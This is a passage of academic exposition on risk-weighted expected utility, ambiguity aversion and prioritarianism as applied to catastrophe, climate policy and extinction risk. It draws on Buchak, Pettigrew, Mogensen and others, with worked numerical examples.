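Suppose officials first know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 10% and 70%, and then learn that it is exactly 40%. Maxmin expected utility favours Restrict at first but Proceed afterwards, because Proceed is now worth 62. Yet the catastrophe is as bad as before, and a 40% chance of it is still high. Someone who wanted precaution because the worst case was terrible would have no reason to change their mind. A risk avoider with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would still choose Restrict, because Proceed would be worth only 39.2 by their weighting.

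Buchak's work on charitable giving shows another difference by comparing three programmes that each raise expected utility by the same amount. Existential insurance makes a terrible event less likely, as a campaign against nuclear weapons might. A steady programme, such as distributing malaria nets, brings a small and nearly certain benefit. An existential lottery ticket makes a wonderful event more likely, and her example is a project to colonise Mars.

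For example, suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −100 and a 5% chance of a triumph worth 100, and the outcome is otherwise worth 0. The insurance cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, and the lottery ticket raises the chance of triumph by one point. The steady programme adds about 1.1 if neither happens. In the last column, nobody knows whether the insurance and the lottery ticket change these chances by 0.5 or 1.5 points.

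| Programme | Gain in expected utility | Gain with *r*(*p*) = *p*² | Lowest gain in expected utility if the effect is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.5 |
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

Risk avoiders prefer the insurance because it improves the worst scenarios. People who are averse only to ambiguity prefer the steady programme, and they rank the other two equally because they don't care whether an uncertain benefit comes in a bad scenario or a good one. Ambiguity aversion supports Restrict in the earlier example only because Restrict's effects are certain. Real precautions often have uncertain effects, and then ambiguity aversion can count against them.

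Maximin doesn't favour the insurance either, because the worst outcome is still possible with it. Buchak notes that a follower of maximin would prefer a programme that adds a little well-being in every scenario, reasoning that if we might die in a nuclear war, "at least we'll all be healthier!"

The two attitudes are independent, so one person can have both. If the chance of catastrophe is between 10% and 50%, someone who uses maxmin expected utility alone chooses Proceed, whose lowest value is 52.5. If they also use *r*(*p*) = *p*², that lowest value falls to about 29 and they choose Restrict.

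Some donors say they avoid existential insurance because their money will probably achieve nothing and they are risk averse. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) reply in *On the desire to make a difference* that this reasoning works only if people are averse to risk in the difference they personally make. People who care about how well the world goes should worry about the risk of disaster rather than the risk that their own contribution is wasted. Greaves and colleagues also show that aversion to risk in one's own impact can lead someone to reject an option that gives the world a better chance of reaching any given level of goodness.

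### A cautious climate policy

Buchak puts invented numbers on the two emissions policies in her climate model. Without limits on emissions (the "industrious" policy), there is a 5% chance of six degrees of warming. With limits (the "precautionary" policy), the chance is 1%. Six degrees of warming is worth −10,000 to future people and −1,000 to present people. If it doesn't happen, everyone gets 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one.

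For future people, the expected utilities are

industrious: 0.05 × (−10,000) + 0.95 × 500 = −25
precautionary: 0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −100.

With *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the industrious policy is worth −10,000 + 0.95^2.5 × 10,500, or about −764, and the precautionary one is worth about −248.

| Group and rule | Industrious | Precautionary |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, expected utility | −25 | −100 |
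| Future people, *p*^2.5 | −764 | −248 |
| Present people, expected utility | 425 | −10 |
| Present people, *p*^2.5 | 319 | −25 |

Present people prefer the industrious policy under either rule, by 435 under expected utility. But if future people are very cautious, they prefer the precautionary policy by more than that, about 516. Buchak argues that future people's preferences should count for at least as much as present people's, because there are at least as many of them and they have more at stake.

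The two policies' expected utilities are so close that slight caution, an exponent of about 1.2, is enough to make future people prefer the precautionary policy instead. Their preference still depends on how much they would give up for precaution. If the industrious policy gave them more than about 1,090 without the warming, rather than 500, even those with an exponent of 2.5 would prefer it.

### Is it rational to weight scenarios this way?

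Buchak argues that people's values and the probabilities of outcomes don't fully determine what they should choose. People also have to decide how to balance prudence (making bad outcomes less bad or less likely) against "venturesomeness" (giving themselves a chance of something very good). She sees no argument that everyone must strike the same balance, and so no reason why the weights must equal the probabilities.

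Many people's choices support her. The economist Maurice Allais found a pattern of choices that expected utility cannot explain, and *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) gives a version of it. Someone might prefer a small benefit for certain to a gamble with a 1% chance of a large benefit, a 1% chance of nothing and a 98% chance of the small benefit. The same person might also prefer a 1% chance of the large benefit to a 2% chance of the small one.

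Suppose the small benefit is worth 1 and the large one 10. The gamble has the higher expected utility in the first choice, 1.08 against 1, and the 1% chance of the large benefit has the higher expected utility in the second. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth only about 0.98, so the person takes the sure thing. In the second choice, the person still prefers the 1% chance of the large benefit, which is worth 0.001 against 0.0004. Risk-weighted expected utility can therefore explain both choices.

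Defenders of expected utility can reply that getting nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a sure thing. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, traces this reply to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. If the regret counts as part of the outcome, the choices may be consistent with expected utility. The reply explains less when nobody will be left to feel regret, as after an extinction.

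Attitudes to risk matter most in choices that people make only once. Buchak compares a coin toss for $10 or nothing with a sure $4. Over hundreds of tosses, nearly everyone would take the gamble, because it is almost certain to pay about $5 a toss. A society can go extinct only once, so it can't rely on outcomes averaging out, and reasonable people might disagree about catastrophic risks for that reason.

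### Whose attitude to risk should count?

If reasonable people differ about how cautious to be, a government has to decide whose attitude to adopt. Buchak's Risk Principle is that when choosing for someone else, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Nobody can then fairly complain that we exposed them to a risk they might reasonably have refused. Since we don't know how future people feel about risk, she concludes that climate policy should be very cautious.

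Buchak illustrates the principle with a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts in a shared car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk. She admits that she can't fully explain why caution should be the default.

She suggests very tentatively that the most cautious reasonable attitude gives the worse half of scenarios about five times as much weight as the better half. An exponent of 2.5 comes close to this. Maximin is far more cautious, because it gives no weight to the chance of a better outcome. She also thinks that if maximin is restricted to cases where people care little about further gains, it will almost never apply, since most policies differ significantly in their outcomes if disaster never comes. Her own rule allows trade-offs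 and satisfies the other principles that Peterson found to conflict with precaution, provided that it gives some weight to any increase in the chance of a better outcome.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, finds the principle too strict. It would forbid taking a risk on someone's behalf even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He prefers to average the attitudes that people probably have, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. To support this, he imagines eight hikers roped together below a dangerous summit. Five would go on and three would turn back, but the leader has no time to ask them. He thinks the leader should turn back.

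Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will share this intuition but explain it differently. They think the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent, whatever those people's attitudes to risk. This explanation also fits the case of a patient who agrees to a risky operation that is likely to help, where the surgeon may go ahead without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

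They also ask why other people's attitudes to risk should matter. If an attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, a policy-maker who cares about people's interests has little reason to adopt it. If it does reflect a person's interests, there is a different problem. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the preferences Allais described, and the policy-maker has two options.

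| Policy and person | 1% chance | 1% chance | 98% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Ann | Small benefit | Small benefit | Small benefit |
| First policy, Bob | Large benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second policy, Ann | Large benefit | Nothing | Small benefit |
| Second policy, Bob | Small benefit | Small benefit | Nothing |

Ann and Bob both prefer the first policy. Yet the two policies have the same chances of producing the same patterns of benefits, and differ only in who gets which benefit. An impartial policy-maker should apparently be indifferent between them, even though everyone judges the first one better for themselves. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that attitudes to risk probably don't reflect people's interests.

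Mogensen instead concludes from the same kind of case that, if we respect people's attitudes to risk, we should evaluate each person's prospects by their own standards and then add up the results. This can give a different answer from adding up everyone's well-being in each scenario and then weighting the scenarios. Suppose the catastrophe in restrict-or-proceed would strike a random half of the population and leave the rest at 100. Average well-being in the catastrophe would still be 52.5, so weighting the scenarios by their averages would never favour Restrict. But each person's chance of being struck would be half the overall chance of catastrophe, and with an exponent of 2.5, everyone would prefer Restrict if that overall chance were above about 66%.

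Mogensen thinks respect requires starting with each person's prospects, but this method doesn't work for people who may never exist, because they have no level of well-being to put into the formula in scenarios without them. Climate policy and extinction both affect who will exist. Pettigrew replies that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected, and moral theory can settle the rest. Mogensen doubts that this would satisfy Ann and Bob, who could point out that the policy-maker had ignored a preference they shared.

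Policies may also affect how cautious future people are. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, a woman can have a cautious child now, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a bold child later, who is certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, since the cautious attitude favors the certain outcome and the bold one favors the gamble. Buchak's default assigns the same cautious attitude to everyone whose attitude is unknown, so it avoids the puzzle as long as nobody knows how bold future people will be. It then works more like a rule of fairness than a way of respecting what those people want.

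### Could caution favour extinction?

If humanity survives, its future might be wonderful or terrible. Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person who wants the greatest total happiness may therefore have to prefer an early, painless extinction. He does not recommend extinction, and he expects many readers to conclude instead that something is wrong with the moral views that imply this preference. He takes no position on whether those readers would be right.

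His model gives a one-in-100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a one-in-10-million chance of a billion years of misery that is as bad as the happiness is good. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance and a value close to zero. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre or much shorter future.

Under expected utility, the happy future counts for 100 times as much as the miserable one, so reducing the risk of extinction is an excellent use of money. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, the happy future has a weight of about one in 32 million, and the miserable one has nearly five times that, about one in 6.7 million. An exponent of 1.5 is well within Buchak's limits, and Pettigrew describes it as only moderately risk averse. Someone with this attitude would prefer a guaranteed 36 to a coin toss between 100 and nothing.

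Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial chance of extinction, but is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. With an exponent of 1.5, the result reverses if that future is between two and three times as good as the miserable one is bad, but with an exponent of 1.6 it doesn't reverse even at eight times.

The result also depends on both extremes being very unlikely, because a power function such as *p*^2.5 drastically reduces the weight on a best case only when that case is improbable. If the happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one 0.1%, the ratio between them would still be 100 to one. But even with an exponent of 2.5, the happy future would get a weight of about 0.32% and the miserable one about 0.25%, so survival would be better.

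Kowalczyk and Venkatesh answer that even a very cautious person should not try to hasten extinction. Whatever one's attitude to risk, moving probability from the miserable future to a better one is better than moving it to extinction. People can work towards this by preventing permanent totalitarianism, war and poverty, and by ending factory farming. Such work also helps people alive today.

They add that trying to bring about extinction would probably make a miserable future more likely. A voluntary end to humanity would require everyone to stop having children, so the realistic methods are violent or reckless. Wars and runaway climate change could leave survivors in a worse world, and advanced AI might take power from humanity without destroying it. This is a strong practical reply, but in theory the rule would still favour extinction on Pettigrew's numbers if someone could choose a painless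 one without side effects.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also describe a case in which risk avoidance undermines its own aims. There are two inhabited planets. Civilisation has a 30% chance of turning all inhabited planets into dystopias, worth −100 each, and will otherwise turn them into utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², humanity rejects this gamble. It can end its own civilisation now or wait, with an even chance of later gaining the technology to prevent the gamble on the other planet too.

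Ending civilisation at once has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, although waiting seems better because it might prevent a second unacceptable gamble. Waiting has the lower value because it adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are extinct, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. A prioritarian who averages moral values over outcomes in the ordinary way avoids this particular puzzle, because the weight on an outcome doesn't depend on which other outcomes are possible.

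### Weighting scenarios and weighting people

Ex post prioritarianism gives extra weight to a person's well-being because its level is low, whereas risk-weighted expected utility gives extra weight to a scenario because it is worse than the option's other scenarios. This difference isn't visible in the original restrict-or-proceed example, where the worst scenario is also the one in which everyone is worst off. Other versions separate the two. In the table below, the risk-weighted rule applies to average well-being, and each figure is the chance of catastrophe above which Restrict is better.

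| Version of the example | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, *p*^2.5 | Ex post prioritarian, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% | 33% | 8% |
| Benign outcome worth 1,000 | 96% | 74% | 12% |
| Every level 20 units higher | 63% | 33% | 26% |
| Only half the people fall to 5 | Restrict is never better | Restrict is never better | 16% |

Risk weighting lets large gains count for more, and it doesn't require a zero point for well-being, since only the differences between outcomes matter. But it gives no special protection to a minority who would suffer while the rest did well. When there is no uncertainty, it gives the same answer as utilitarianism, so it would favor moving Nagel's family to the suburb.

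Only a very strict prioritarian gets thresholds as low as 8% in the original example. Risk weighting would need an exponent of about 12 to match that figure, which would give the worse half of scenarios over 4,000 times the weight of the better half. Buchak suggests a limit of five, and within that limit risk weighting matches only a prioritarian whose γ is slightly below 1.

The rules also treat death tolls differently. An ex post prioritarian is indifferent between 80 million certain deaths and a 1% chance that all eight billion people die. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² is applied to total well-being, the certain deaths are only as bad as a 0.5% chance of everyone dying. Risk weighting provides the aversion to catastrophe that ordinary prioritarianism lacks, but only if policy-makers add up well-being in each scenario before they weight the scenarios. If they first work out each person's prospects,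 everyone has a 1% chance of dying either way, so the weighting does not favor either option.

Risk weighting supports climate precaution better than prioritarian weighting does when people expect to grow richer. In the earlier example of a $1,000 loss a century from now, if growth was certain, prioritarian weighting with γ at 1 lowered the amount worth paying today from $138 to $83. Risk weighting leaves it at $138 because it gives no extra weight to present people for being poorer. If there is instead a 10% chance of economic decline, risk weighting with an exponent of 2 raises the utilitarian figure from $397 to about $630, while ex post prioritarian weighting raises it to $486.

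Buchak has also used risk weighting behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where it becomes a way of weighting people. Someone who has an equal chance of being anyone and uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives three-quarters of the weight to the worse-off half of society. Buchak calls this view relative prioritarianism, and *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019) places it between Harsanyi's utilitarianism and Rawls's absolute priority for the worst off. The weight depends on a person's rank in society, so it differs from Parfit's priority for people at a low absolute level of well-being. Stefánsson adds that ambiguity aversion behind the veil leads to a form of egalitarianism with a quite different structure.

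A society could use both kinds of weighting, first applying γ to value each outcome and then *r* to weight the scenarios. In restrict-or-proceed, γ = 1 alone gives a threshold of 31% and *r*(*p*) = *p*² alone gives 39%, while together they give about 17%. Anyone who combines them needs a separate reason for each, because ex post prioritarianism already makes people more cautious about a risk they all share.

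Risk weighting, like prioritarian weighting, may need only a range of probabilities to settle a choice. If we know only that the chance of catastrophe is between 35% and 80%, expected utility can't settle the choice in restrict-or-proceed, but risk weighting with an exponent of 2.5 favours Restrict across the whole range. Prioritarians also need to know how well off each person would be, while risk weighting can work with a single value for each scenario. But a society that uses risk weighting has to agree on how cautious it may reasonably be on behalf of people it can't ask.
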